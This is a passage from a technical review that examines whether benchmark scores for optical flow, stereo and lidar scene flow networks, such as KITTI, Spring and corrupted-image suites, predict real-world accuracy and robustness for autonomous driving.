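How well a score predicts results elsewhere depends on the error measure. With EPE in place of WAUC, the correlation drops to 0.884 for KITTI and 0.043 for Spring. A few very large errors dominate EPE, and they don't track a network's general accuracy. On Spring, for example, RAFT and SEA-RAFT (L) have almost the same WAUC, 93.25% and 92.55%, but EPEs of 0.66 and 3.45 pixels.

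### Effective robustness

Since good networks tend to be good everywhere, a high score on KITTI may only mean that a network is accurate in general. Bauer and colleagues wanted to know which designs transfer better than their general accuracy would suggest. They borrowed a measure from image classification, effective robustness (ER), which is the network's score on the new dataset minus the score that the trend predicts for it:

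$$\text{ER} = \text{WAUC}_{\text{new}} - \operatorname{expit}\big(a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(\text{WAUC}_{\text{familiar}}) + b\big).$$

The function $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and expit is its inverse. Using them keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%, and means that a perfect score on the familiar dataset gives a perfect predicted score on the new one. The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the trend to all 20 networks, separately for each new dataset.

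The supplement to *On the Generalization of Optical Flow* gives the figures for an example using RAFT on KITTI. The KITTI trend line has slope $a = 0.741$ and intercept $b = -0.507$. RAFT has a WAUC of 78.80% on FlyingThings3D, and logit(0.7880) is 1.313. The trend gives $0.741 \times 1.313 - 0.507 = 0.466$, which expit converts to an expected WAUC of 61.4% on KITTI. RAFT's actual score is 63.30%, so its effective robustness is about +1.9 points, or +1.84 in the published table, which uses unrounded numbers.

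SEA-RAFT (L) has a WAUC of 85.69% on FlyingThings3D, which predicts a WAUC of 69.4% on KITTI. Its actual KITTI score is 67.06%, so its effective robustness there is about −2.4. Averaged over the six datasets, effective robustness is +1.69 for RAFT and −1.04 for SEA-RAFT (L).

SEA-RAFT (L) is still almost 4 points more accurate on KITTI, so it is the better choice of the two for roads like KITTI's. Effective robustness is instead useful for finding out which design features help or hurt transfer.

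Effective robustness can also make weak networks look good, as Bauer and colleagues acknowledge, because a network can raise it by doing worse on familiar data while doing equally well on unfamiliar data. FlowNet2, from 2017, has the highest average effective robustness in the study, +2.66, but a WAUC of only 53.56% on KITTI. Effective robustness has stagnated or fallen over about five years, which their abstract describes as a recent decline in generalisation, but accuracy on unfamiliar data has risen. RAFT, from 2020, has a WAUC of 63.30% on KITTI, and CCMR+, from 2024, has 71.90%.

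Chance in training could also produce small deviations from the trend. To check, Bauer and colleagues trained RAFT dozens of times with different batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths. The networks differed in accuracy but lay on a line nearly parallel to the trend for the Driving dataset, so their effective robustness hardly varied. On Sintel, KITTI and VIPER the line was less parallel to the trend, but RAFTs of similar accuracy still had similar effective robustness.

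### What attention does to transfer

Attention lets each position in an image draw on information from any other position. GMA, a 2021 extension of RAFT, uses it to estimate the motion of hidden points from visible points that look similar. Three pairs of networks in the study differ mainly in whether they have an attention module.

| Network without the module | Average ER | WAUC on KITTI | Network with it | Average ER | WAUC on KITTI |
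|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | +1.69 | 63.30% | GMA | +0.96 | 61.40% |
| MatchFlow (R) | +1.16 | 66.67% | MatchFlow (G) | +0.49 | 65.10% |
| MS-RAFT+ | +0.78 | 71.50% | CCMR+ | +0.40 | 71.90% |

The module lowered effective robustness in all three pairs and accuracy on KITTI in two of them. Bauer and colleagues suggest that attention may pick up irrelevant details from distant parts of the image, or may need more training data than C+T provides. GMFlow+, which relies on attention throughout, did much worse, with its simplest version averaging −10.55.

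There are only three pairs, and the differences of 0.4 to 0.7 points are no larger than how much one network's score typically varies between datasets. SKFlow also contains the GMA module and averages +1.76, slightly more than RAFT. Bauer and colleagues credit its larger filters, which let it use more of the surrounding image at each step. Networks that work at several image scales, such as MS-RAFT+, also did well. The number of weights made no visible difference, since the smallest network, RPKNet, and the largest, FlowNet2, both had positive scores.

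### Which datasets resemble each other

Bauer and colleagues also ranked the networks by effective robustness on each dataset and compared the rankings, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on KITTI was closest to the one on VIPER, a rendered driving dataset (0.65). The ranking on HD1K was closest to the one on Spring, an animated film (0.66).

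The coefficient between KITTI and HD1K, the only two real driving sets in the study, was just 0.37. The likely reason is that KITTI and VIPER contain many long motions, while those in HD1K and Spring are mostly short. When predicting which design will transfer unusually well to a particular road, the car's speed relative to the camera's frame rate may therefore matter more than whether the test images are real or even show a road.

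### Fine-tuning on KITTI hurts elsewhere

Most of the networks also have published checkpoints from later training stages, which let us follow one network as it trains on more data. In the table, "mixed" is the stage that combines FlyingThings3D, Sintel, KITTI and HD1K, and "KITTI" is the final stage on KITTI alone. The numbers are WAUC scores.

| Network | Trained up to | KITTI | Driving | VIPER | Spring |
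|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | C+T | 63.3% | 58.6% | 64.2% | 93.3% |
| RAFT | mixed | 75.2% | 65.9% | 66.4% | 94.0% |
| RAFT | KITTI | 85.5% | 61.9% | 59.3% | 87.0% |
| SEA-RAFT (L) | C+T | 67.1% | 65.7% | 65.4% | 92.6% |
| SEA-RAFT (L) | mixed | 83.6% | 72.1% | 69.9% | 94.8% |
| SEA-RAFT (L) | KITTI | 84.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 91.3% |

The KITTI column covers the public scenes. Both networks trained on these from the mixed stage onwards, so the later figures partly reflect memorization. Neither network trained on the datasets in the other three columns. On all three, both networks improved after the mixed stage and got worse after the last stage. RAFT did worse on VIPER after KITTI training than before any fine-tuning, even though VIPER also shows driving.

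SEA-RAFT (L) loses much less, at most 3.5 points. FlowFormer follows the same pattern as RAFT, rising from 61.4% to 67.5% on VIPER and then falling to 61.2%. On this evidence, the mixed checkpoint is a better choice than the one behind the KITTI leaderboard entry for a car that will drive outside the Karlsruhe area, where KITTI was recorded.

However, all three of the unfamiliar datasets at this stage are rendered, so the drops in score could partly come from the network adapting to real cameras. RAFT's score on the real images of HD1K also fell, from 89.2% to 86.7%, but it had trained on HD1K in the mixed stage and may have lost what it learned there.

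### Real video outside the benchmarks

Reijalt and colleagues asked whether scores on the accepted benchmarks, including KITTI, predict accuracy on many kinds of real video. Their 8,204 image pairs come from three collections, each with its own method of obtaining ground truth.

FlowFactor, a dataset made for the study, has 1,000 image pairs in four groups of 250, each meant to isolate one difficulty: motions of at least 25 pixels, repetitive textures, points that leave the frame or become hidden behind something, and lighting changes in a static scene. In the lighting group the true flow is zero everywhere, so any motion in the output is an error. In the other groups, annotators marked five points per pair by hand. They chose hidden points on flat surfaces and interpolated their motion from the visible part of the surface.

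TAP-Flow has 3,757 frame pairs from 30 DAVIS videos in which people had already tracked points on up to five objects. Reijalt and colleagues paired frames three to six steps apart and kept the points visible in both. Slow Flow has 3,447 frame pairs filmed with high-speed cameras. Objects move little between high-speed frames, so software can track the motion accurately from frame to frame and add it up. The Slow Flow sequences include motions of 100 to 300 pixels, with different amounts of blur.

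Hand-marked points are less exact than rendered ground truth. When five other people marked 100 of the FlowFactor points again, their marks were 0.58 pixels from the original ones on average. Reijalt and colleagues therefore scored every collection with Fl-all, whose 3-pixel threshold is well above that disagreement.

Five points are enough, even in an image of 1280 by 720 pixels, to compare networks on the kind of point people choose, which is typically a bright spot or an edge. The networks were ranked on two separate sets of five points from the same 60 TAP-Flow pairs, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95. This doesn't show how the networks compare on blank asphalt, where nobody can mark a point reliably.

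### Where the relation breaks down

They tested about 40 networks, all with C+T checkpoints. Networks with lower error on KITTI, Sintel final or Spring also tended to have lower error on each of the three real collections. Among the networks that beat RAFT, this trend flattened or reversed. The table shows the share of wrong points for some of the networks, along with the KITTI errors that Reijalt and colleagues measured.

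| Network | KITTI 2015 | FlowFactor | Slow Flow | TAP-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetS | 51.2% | 62.5% | 40.0% | 68.3% |
| PWC-Net | 33.0% | 34.0% | 31.7% | 44.8% |
| RAFT | 17.0% | 16.6% | 29.4% | 33.4% |
| FlowFormer | 15.0% | 10.1% | 28.5% | 34.9% |
| RPKNet | 13.0% | 14.4% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| SEA-RAFT (L) | 12.4% | 20.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| DPFlow | 11.1% | 15.5% | 29.1% | 31.4% |
| WAFT (Depth Anything V2) | 10.1% | 12.7% | 28.1% | 37.8% |

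The errors fall in every column from FlowNetS to RAFT. After RAFT, the KITTI error keeps falling, but most networks' error on Slow Flow stays close to RAFT's. SEA-RAFT (L) is six years newer than PWC-Net and has a much lower error on KITTI, but a higher error on both Slow Flow and TAP-Flow.

Among the 19 networks in the published tables that beat RAFT on KITTI, KITTI error has almost no relation to error on real video. The correlation between the two would be clearly positive if KITTI still predicted real-video accuracy, but it is −0.18 for FlowFactor, −0.13 for Slow Flow and 0.00 for TAP-Flow. The negative values are too close to zero to suggest a reversed relation. Three of the 19 networks are versions of SEA-RAFT. Without them, the correlation for TAP-Flow rises to 0.30, but the other two stay near zero.

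In FlowFactor's tests where only the light changes, SEA-RAFT (L) shows false motion at 15.5% of pixels, compared with 6.9% for RAFT. The smallest SEA-RAFT model and GMA have similar errors on KITTI (14.7% and 16.5%), but their errors in FlowFactor's lighting group are 22.2% and 7.4%. A KITTI score can hide such a difference because it averages over whatever lighting changes occur in the road scenes.

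No network did well in every group. FlowFormer++ was the best on large motions, with 4.7% of points wrong, but came 21st on lighting, with 12.5%. The version of WAFT in the table was the best on lighting, with 1.0%, but came 21st on large motions, with 29.7%. Leading networks that did well on large motions and repetitive textures tended to do worse on lighting and hidden points. With 250 pairs per group, differences of a few points can be chance, but the gaps between FlowFormer++ and WAFT are far larger.

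### Does more training data help?

Reijalt and colleagues compared checkpoints trained on different amounts of data. Some had trained on TartanAir, which adds more than a million rendered pairs. The checkpoints with the most training data did not have the lowest errors on real video. The most accurate on FlowFactor had trained on C+T alone or on C+T with a small amount of more realistic data from Sintel, KITTI and HD1K.

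This comparison mixes the effects of training data and network design, because most networks came with their own training recipe. SEA-RAFT and WAFT are both listed as using TartanAir, yet their FlowFactor results are far apart, so adding rendered data doesn't reliably fix the problem. It can still help with driving images, since further training on Virtual KITTI 2 halved RAFT's error on KITTI.

Bauer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by following the same networks from stage to stage. The mixed stage, the one with a little realistic data, improved average accuracy on every unfamiliar dataset, so the same addition helped in both studies.

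### Why the two studies don't conflict

Bauer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.977 between scores on FlyingThings3D and KITTI, while Reijalt and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores on KITTI and real video among good networks. Much of the difference between these findings comes from how similar the compared networks are. In the first study, the trend predicts KITTI scores from 30% for the weakest network to 71% for the strongest. Individual networks score 2 or 3 points above or below the trend, which is small compared with that 41-point range. But the 12 networks that beat RAFT on FlyingThings3D have predicted scores between 63% and 71%, so deviations of 2 or 3 points are large compared with the differences between them.

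The effect shows up when the correlations are recalculated for those 12 networks from the WAUC scores in Bauer and colleagues' supplement.

| New dataset | Correlation with FlyingThings3D, all 20 networks | The 12 networks better than RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Sintel | 0.993 | 0.83 |
| Driving | 0.982 | 0.95 |
| KITTI | 0.977 | 0.77 |
| HD1K | 0.931 | 0.81 |
| VIPER | 0.819 | 0.28 |
| Spring | 0.667 | −0.08 |

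Every correlation falls. A better FlyingThings3D score still helps in choosing among the 12 networks for KITTI and HD1K, but it is almost no help for Spring and VIPER. The same statistical effect must account for part of what Reijalt and colleagues saw after they removed the weaker networks. With only 12 networks, one unusual network can change these correlations a lot, as GMFlow+ does on Spring.

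Their test material also differs, since handheld video, sports, animals and staged lighting changes make up most of the 8,204 pairs, and little of it resembles the view from a moving car. A network could be the best choice for roads and still do badly on a static room where someone switches on a lamp. The study therefore doesn't show that a KITTI score fails to predict accuracy on other roads. The most relevant evidence on that question comes from HD1K, the other real driving set, where the correlation between the C+T networks' scores and their FlyingThings3D scores was still 0.81 among the leaders.

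KITTI's images are real, but it also failed as a predictor. Scores on its 200 scenes from one city predicted results on other real video no better than scores on a rendered film did. Replacing a synthetic benchmark with a real one doesn't solve the problem if the real one is narrow.

The studies agree on RPKNet, which has a clearly positive effective robustness and the best average rank on real video, and on the SEA-RAFT variants, which do poorly by both measures. They disagree on attention, which looks harmful in the first study, but FlowFormer++ and FlowFormer depend on it and rank second and third on real video. GMA and RAFT tie on average rank. The evidence against attention is therefore weaker than it appears from the three matched pairs.

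### Scores that point the wrong way: motion from laser points

The strongest claim that a benchmark can mislead comes from a related field, lidar scene flow. Its methods estimate the 3D motion of each point between two laser scans, without camera images. Researchers usually compared them on FlyingThings3D and on stereoKITTI, a set of 3D points calculated from KITTI's 2015 ground truth. In *Re-Evaluating LiDAR Scene Flow*, Chodosh, Ramanan and Lucey (2024) trained and tested several leading methods on real scans from Argoverse 2, nuScenes and Waymo. They compared each method's error on moving objects with the stereoKITTI error its developers had reported.

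On all three datasets, methods with better stereoKITTI scores tended to do worse on real scans. The plotted values for this negative relation lie between about −0.05 and −0.35, though Chodosh and colleagues call them correlations in one place and slopes of the fitted lines in another.

These correlations are weak evidence because each line is based on only four methods, and with four points a correlation of −0.35 can easily arise by chance. Chodosh and colleagues also left out a fifth method, EgoFlow, as an outlier. It had unusually high errors on both stereoKITTI and the real scans, so including it would have made the correlation more positive. Two of the four methods also have identical rows in the Waymo table, which is probably a copying mistake. The safe conclusion is that stereoKITTI scores did not help to pick the better method.

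Their explanation of why this happened is better supported, because they tested parts of it separately. The first part is that every point in one stereoKITTI scan has an exact partner in the next, whereas a real scanner's beams land in slightly different places each time. Methods usually draw 8,192 of about 90,000 points at random from each scan, which was supposed to break up the pairs, but about $8192 \times 8192 / 90000 \approx 745$ complete pairs remain on average. That is plenty to work out the motions in a street scene, which contains only a handful of separate ones.

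StereoKITTI and FlyingThings3D also have an unrealistic share of moving points. In real scans, 85% to 100% of the points are static, compared with 75% to 85% in stereoKITTI and none in FlyingThings3D. This made an old method, iterative closest point (ICP), look bad. ICP shifts and turns one scan until it fits the other, which works well if almost everything is static. When Chodosh and colleagues resampled Argoverse 2 scans so that 20% of the points moved, ICP fell well behind a method that optimises the flow for each scene. On the original scans, ICP estimated the car's own motion better than any of the trained networks, except on Waymo, where one network that includes a form of ICP did better.

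Moving cars in stereoKITTI can be recognized by the density of their points. KITTI's makers replaced each moving car with a computer model, which gives it unusually dense points, while parked cars have the sparse points of the laser. Chodosh and colleagues trained a small network to label points as moving or not. It received only the neighbours within 5 cm of each point and nothing from the second scan, so it had no information about motion. The overlap between the points it labelled as moving and the true moving points (intersection divided by union) was 0.83. On real Argoverse scans, the same kind of network reached 0.16.

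To find out how much the networks gained from training, they built a method that uses none. It lines up the scans, removes the ground, optimises the flow for that scene alone, and makes each cluster of points move as a rigid object. Its average error on moving objects was 10.5 cm on Argoverse 2 and 6.1 cm on nuScenes, compared with 15.5 cm and 14.5 cm for the best trained network on each.

They had trained the networks themselves, on one graphics processor each, so poor tuning could explain part of that lead. They therefore also compared their method with other teams' published results. On nuScenes, scored with another team's procedure, its error on moving points was 6.3 cm, compared with 10.5 cm for the best earlier method without labels and 7.0 cm for a network trained with full labels.

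The laser results apply only partly to cameras, because optical flow networks never receive the dense points that mark a moving car. Both fields share a KITTI test set that other researchers converted for a new purpose. LidarKITTI, a later dataset, attaches the same KITTI labels to the original laser scans. PointPWC-Net, trained with full labels, has an error of 71 cm on LidarKITTI, while the four methods in the stereoKITTI comparison had reported errors of roughly 5 to 25 cm on the converted points.

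## Rain, darkness and camera faults: artificial damage as a substitute for real conditions, from 2021

The KITTI team recorded in fair daylight and dropped badly lit scenes, so KITTI scores don't measure performance in rain, fog or darkness. Flow ground truth is hard to obtain in those conditions because raindrops and fog scatter the laser beam, and human annotators struggle to match points between dark images. According to Reijalt and colleagues, some teams, including one working on bad weather, outline objects by hand and interpolate the flow inside the outline.

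Artificially damaged images don't need new labels. If a program adds noise to a KITTI image pair, nothing in the scene moves, so the existing ground truth still holds. Researchers call such changes corruptions. The usual set comes from image classification and includes noise, blur, compression, and simulated snow, frost and fog.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) tested these corruptions on flow networks as a side experiment. The paper was mainly about adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes computed to do as much harm as possible. The attacks ruined the estimated flow, but all the networks withstood most of the ordinary corruptions. Later tests with more demanding weather effects found flow networks less robust.

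### RobustSpring: weather added to a film

Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, applied 20 corruptions to the 2,000 test frames of Spring, a benchmark made from an animated film. They tested nine flow networks, two scene flow networks (which estimate motion in 3D) and six versions of four stereo networks. None had been trained on Spring.

Their weather effects respect the 3D scene. Rain and snow particles follow paths through space, so they appear at matching positions in the left and right cameras and move between frames. Their fog follows a standard model in which light from a surface at distance $Z$ fades and the grey of the fog, $A$, replaces it:

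$$I^c = I e^{-\beta Z} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta Z}).$$

If half of the light from a surface gets through the fog at 50 m, a quarter gets through at 100 m. Computing this requires depth, which isn't public for Spring's test frames, so the team estimated it with MS-RAFT+. That network is also one of the nine under test, but the team used its depths only to place the fog and particles.

The team then tuned the strength of each corruption until the damaged images had about the target structural similarity to the originals, where a score of 1 means identical. The target was 0.7 for most corruptions and 0.2 for noise, because the score is more sensitive to noise.

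Each network's score is the average distance between its flow on the clean images, $f(I)$, and its flow on the damaged ones, $f(I^c)$:

$$R^s = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega} \lVert f_i(I) - f_i(I^c)\rVert,$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of scored pixels. The score needs no ground truth and measures stability, not accuracy. A network that gives the same wrong answer in sunshine and in rain gets a perfect 0, as Oei and colleagues point out.

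The table gives EPE on clean images and the change in flow, in pixels, under the corruptions.

| Network | Clean EPE | Change, average of 20 | Change, median of 20 | Change in rain | Pixels that change by more than 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 1.20 | 16.73 | 17.5% |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 8.60 | 40.9% |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 3.62 | 1.71 | 19.99 | 23.4% |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 3.77 | 2.14 | 11.13 | 21.5% |
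| GMA | 0.91 | 4.03 | 1.39 | 33.00 | 21.5% |
| SPyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 2.82 | 18.20 | 38.3% |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 2.60 | 42.41 | 20.2% |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 1.47 | 63.71 | 18.8% |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 7.25 | 2.77 | 40.18 | 31.7% |

Most corruptions had little effect. SEA-RAFT's flow changed by less than 2 pixels under 14 of the 20, which fits the 2021 result. Rain, snow, frost and spatter on the lens account for about 70% of the total change in its flow, so ranking methods by average largely reflects how they handle weather. FlowNet2 ranks eighth by average but third by median, because it is among the steadiest networks under noise and the worst in rain. GMFlow ranks second by average but has the largest share of pixels whose flow changes by more than 1 pixel. SPyNet ranks above RAFT by average, although its error on clean images is almost three times RAFT's.

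Oei and colleagues tested whether the rain score is unfair to networks that track falling raindrops, since the drops' motion in the image is real. They left out the pixels that the rain had altered. Even when they left out all of these pixels, about 90% of the image, the scores changed by at most 5%. Rain therefore disturbs the estimated flow between the drops about as much as on them.

Stereo networks were much more sensitive to some kinds of damage than to others. In rain, RAFT-Stereo's disparities changed by 79 pixels on average, compared with 0.7 when only the colour saturation changed. LEAStereo's changed by 22 pixels in rain but by 77 to 85 pixels under the four kinds of noise.

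*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) covers more networks with simpler corruptions. It tests 57 flow checkpoints on three datasets with 23 corruptions and nine adversarial attacks. The group found that the methods with the best scores on the standard benchmarks were unreliable and generalised poorly. They also built a similar suite for stereo.

### KITTI with artificial damage

*Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, by Yi, Shi and colleagues, applies 24 corruptions to real images, each at five strengths. It is a revised version of their 2024 paper *Benchmarking the Robustness of Optical Flow Estimation to Corruptions*. Seven of the corruptions differ between the two frames. For example, an over-exposed second frame imitates a camera that has just left a tunnel and has not yet adjusted. Snowflakes fall in the same direction in both frames, but the program draws them at new positions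 in the second, so a flake in one frame has no true match in the other.

Yi and colleagues applied 20 of the corruptions to 80 of KITTI's public image pairs to make KITTI-FC, and kept the other 120 pairs for fine-tuning. The other four corruptions, blur from moving objects and three video faults, need more frames than KITTI supplies, so they tested these on first-person GoPro video, which has no ground truth. At ten frames a second, compression commonly used by video cameras changed RAFT's estimated flow by 5.2 pixels on average, and transmission errors changed it by 1.4.

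Because KITTI has ground truth, they could also report how much the error itself changes:

$$R^d = \text{EPE}_{\text{damaged}} - \text{EPE}_{\text{clean}}.$$

If the true flow at a pixel is (10, 0), a network that predicts (10, 0) on the clean pair and (13, 4) on the damaged pair has $R^s = 5$ and $R^d = +5$. If the two predictions are swapped, $R^s$ is still 5 but $R^d$ is −5, because the damage reduced the error.

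Networks often struggle most with damage that looks less severe to a person. KITTI-FC's fog alters pixel values far more on average than JPEG compression does, but it raised RAFT's EPE only from 4.3 to 6.3. JPEG compression raised it to 10.3, and droplets on the lens raised it to 21.5. Yi and colleagues explain that compression and droplets destroy the local detail that matching relies on, while fog and colour changes leave it in place.

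The small effect of fog is less reassuring for driving than it looks, because real fog hides distant objects first. At KITTI's frame rate, a point 50 m ahead moves fewer than 4 pixels between frames, so a network could miss a distant car entirely and its average error in pixels would hardly rise.

The next table adds each reported change, averaged over the five strengths, to the network's clean EPE. "Before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning on the 120 undamaged KITTI pairs, which followed training on FlyingChairs, FlyingThings3D, Sintel and HD1K.

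| Network | Fine-tuning | Clean | Low light | Fog | Frost | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | before | 4.3 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 27.8 | 14.0 |
| RAFT | after | 1.8 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| SEA-RAFT | before | 3.8 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 26.7 | 15.9 |
| SEA-RAFT | after | 1.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 18.0 | 44.2 |
| DPFlow | before | 3.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 26.7 | 13.6 |
| DPFlow | after | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 18.3 | 11.6 |
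| SAMFlow-H | before | 3.8 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 27.3 | 10.8 |
| SAMFlow-H | after | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 21.8 | 10.6 |

Fine-tuning on fair-weather roads reduced the error in fog and frost for every network in the table, but it made RAFT two and a half times worse in snow and SEA-RAFT almost three times worse. Of the 14 trained versions that Yi and colleagues tested before and after fine-tuning, nine got worse in snow. The other five included all three versions of SAMFlow, which uses features from a large network trained on photographs. DPFlow improved without such features, so they can't be the whole explanation. After fine-tuning, SEA-RAFT and DPFlow are 0.2 pixels apart on clean images but 33 pixels apart in snow, so leaderboard scores would not have revealed the problem.

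The low-light test is a crude imitation of night. The program subtracts a fixed amount from every pixel's brightness, and at the strongest setting a pixel of average brightness in KITTI turns black. A real camera at night keeps its shutter open longer, which blurs motion, and amplifies the signal, which adds noise.

In a few cases the damage lowered the error. Yi and colleagues suggest that the damage hides misleading detail the networks had learned to rely on. For most trained networks these reductions are 0.1 or 0.2 pixels on 80 image pairs, too small to support that explanation.

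### Do the results carry over to real conditions?

Oei and colleagues conclude that their results carry over to real performance, based on a test on KITTI's noisiest 10% of frames, which would be about 20 of the 200 public scenes. No clean copies of those frames exist, so they divided the difference between each network's error on noisy and less noisy frames by its error on clean data. Networks that were relatively steady under RobustSpring's noise were mostly steady on KITTI too. The exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected, perhaps because it had been trained on KITTI images.

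This supports the claim for sensor noise but not for the rain and snow that determine the RobustSpring average, because KITTI contains neither. Even for noise, the comparison is imperfect because the 20 scenes also differ from the others in content, and a program that estimates noise from a single picture can mistake fine texture for noise.

Most of the evidence for using artificial weather as a substitute for real weather comes from another task, semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street photographs, and tested them on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. The same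 group's stereo suite relies on this comparison to connect its scores to real conditions.

Across networks, the average score under artificial damage had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on ACDC. The match between individual conditions varied much more.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
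| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The low figure for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption in the standard set makes images lighter. The paper concludes that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, with exceptions for some types. A correlation of 0.759 leaves about 40% of the variation between networks unexplained, which is a lot for a carmaker choosing between two good ones.

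Segmentation also works on one image at a time, while a flow network compares two. Rain streaks or snowflakes that change position between the two images create false matches, an error that segmentation can't make. A correlation found for segmentation therefore may not hold for flow.

Bauer and colleagues take the opposite view in a short passage of their study of effective robustness. They cite image-classification studies in which networks that withstood artificial corruptions were not reliably better on new datasets, and give this as their reason for testing flow networks directly on other datasets. They did not test whether the same holds for optical flow. Two of the three, Bruhn and Schmalfuss, also co-wrote *RobustSpring* and *FlowBench*, so the two views come partly from the same researchers.

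The two views also conflict less than they seem to. Bauer and colleagues consider any new dataset, where motions, scenes and cameras all change. A network could handle real rain because it handles artificial rain and still do badly in a city with different streets and a faster car.

The flow suites also rank networks differently. Four trained networks appear in both RobustSpring and KITTI-FC. From steadiest to least steady, the order is SEA-RAFT, FlowFormer, GMA, RAFT by RobustSpring's average, and RAFT, GMA, SEA-RAFT, FlowFormer on KITTI-FC before fine-tuning. The two suites differ in base images, training stages and averaging, and four networks is a small sample. Yi and colleagues found a similar problem within their own suite, where the rankings of five methods on KITTI and on GoPro video had a correlation of only 0.30. They call the suite a diagnostic proxy that doesn't replace recordings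 of bad weather.

### Real changes of light

Recordings of bad weather with reference measurements exist for depth and stereo. DrivingStereo has subsets for rainy and foggy days, and nuScenes includes drives at night and in rain. Their lidar measures distances, not the image motion of each point, so researchers can't use it directly to compare the accuracy of flow networks.

For flow, the closest test with real images is the lighting group of Reijalt and colleagues' FlowFactor, where nothing moves. They found that networks' accuracy on this group correlated with their accuracy on the Slow Flow videos about as strongly as their accuracy on large motions did (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74). The table compares three of the networks that also appear in both artificial suites.

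| Network | RobustSpring, brightness: change in flow | KITTI-FC, one frame over-exposed: change in flow | Real lighting changes: pixels with false motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.92 | 3.3 | 6.9% |
| GMA | 0.36 | 2.9 | 7.4% |
| SEA-RAFT | 0.21 | 3.1 | 15.5% |

SEA-RAFT was the steadiest network under artificial brightness changes to Spring's frames, and about level with the others when one KITTI frame was too bright. Under real lighting changes, its large version was clearly the worst of the three.

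The way the suites simulate lighting probably explains much of the difference. RobustSpring changes brightness smoothly over time, so neighbouring frames stay alike, and KITTI-FC brightens a whole frame by one factor. A real shadow or patch of glare has an edge, and when that edge moves across a stationary wall, a network can mistake the edge's movement for the wall's.

The comparison is limited because the three tests used different training stages and scores. In a smaller test of four networks, also with a static camera and changing light, SEA-RAFT was among the steadier ones, so its weakness may depend on the scenes. Oei and colleagues acknowledge that RobustSpring leaves out effects such as moving and coloured light, glare, and bloom (the halo around a bright lamp), all of which a car meets at night in the headlights of oncoming traffic.

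## What a benchmark score can support in a vehicle

An estimate can be wrong enough to cause a crash and still count as correct on KITTI. With KITTI's focal length of about 700 pixels and its cameras 54 cm apart, a car 30 m ahead has a disparity of

$$d = \frac{700 \times 0.54}{30} = 12.6 \text{ pixels}.$$

If a stereo method estimates a disparity of 9.7 pixels for a car about 30 m away, which is 2.9 pixels too few, it places the car at 39 m. KITTI still counts the pixel as correct because the error is below its 3-pixel threshold. For a car at 30 m, the threshold accepts any estimate between about 24 m and 39 m.

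Suppose a method's disparities are 2.9 pixels too low everywhere, as they would be if the two cameras had drifted about a quarter of a degree out of alignment. Its error rate under KITTI's rule is 0%. A car that travels at 50 km/h, takes one second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop. If the car starts to react when the method puts a stationary obstacle at 28 m, the obstacle is really 23 m away, and the car hits it at about 30 km/h.

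Much smaller errors cause trouble if they change from frame to frame. If the estimated disparity of that car 30 m ahead drops from 12.6 to 11.6 pixels within a tenth of a second, the car appears to move 2.6 m farther away, at about 93 km/h. Both estimates count as correct under KITTI's rule. Driving software can smooth its estimates over several frames, but then it reacts later to real movements.

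The flow threshold is just as lenient with slow objects. A pedestrian 35 m ahead who crosses the road at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm between frames, or 2.8 pixels in the image. If the camera is standing still, a flow network that detects no motion at all is within the threshold on every pixel of that pedestrian. (KITTI 2015 wouldn't score those pixels anyway, because it masks out pedestrians.)

A score averaged over pixels changes little when a method gets small objects wrong. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide covers about 460 pixels at 30 m, which is 0.1% of a KITTI image. The back of a car 10 m away covers almost 30 times as much. A stereo network could get the distance to one such pedestrian wrong in every scene, and its error rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

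### Scoring by object class and speed

The clearest study of this problem comes from lidar scene flow, the estimation of 3D motion between two laser scans. *I Can't Believe It's Not Scene Flow!* (Khatri, Vedder and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual score, which averages the error over three groups of points: moving objects, stationary objects and the background. By that score, the best methods were off by about 5 cm. That is small compared with a car, but it is about a third of the 14 cm that a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves between scans taken ten times a second.

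In Argoverse 2, cars and other vehicles account for 15% of the laser points, while pedestrians and other vulnerable road users account for fewer than 1%. The error on "moving objects" is therefore almost entirely error on vehicles. *CorrelationFlow* (2026) also notes that a method can fail completely on pedestrians and still do well on such benchmarks.

Khatri and colleagues sorted the points by object class and then by true speed, in steps such as 0.4 to 0.8 m/s. They divided the average error in each step by the average speed there, both measured over the same interval, and averaged the results for each class:

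$$E_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \frac{\text{average error in speed step } b}{\text{average speed in step } b}.$$

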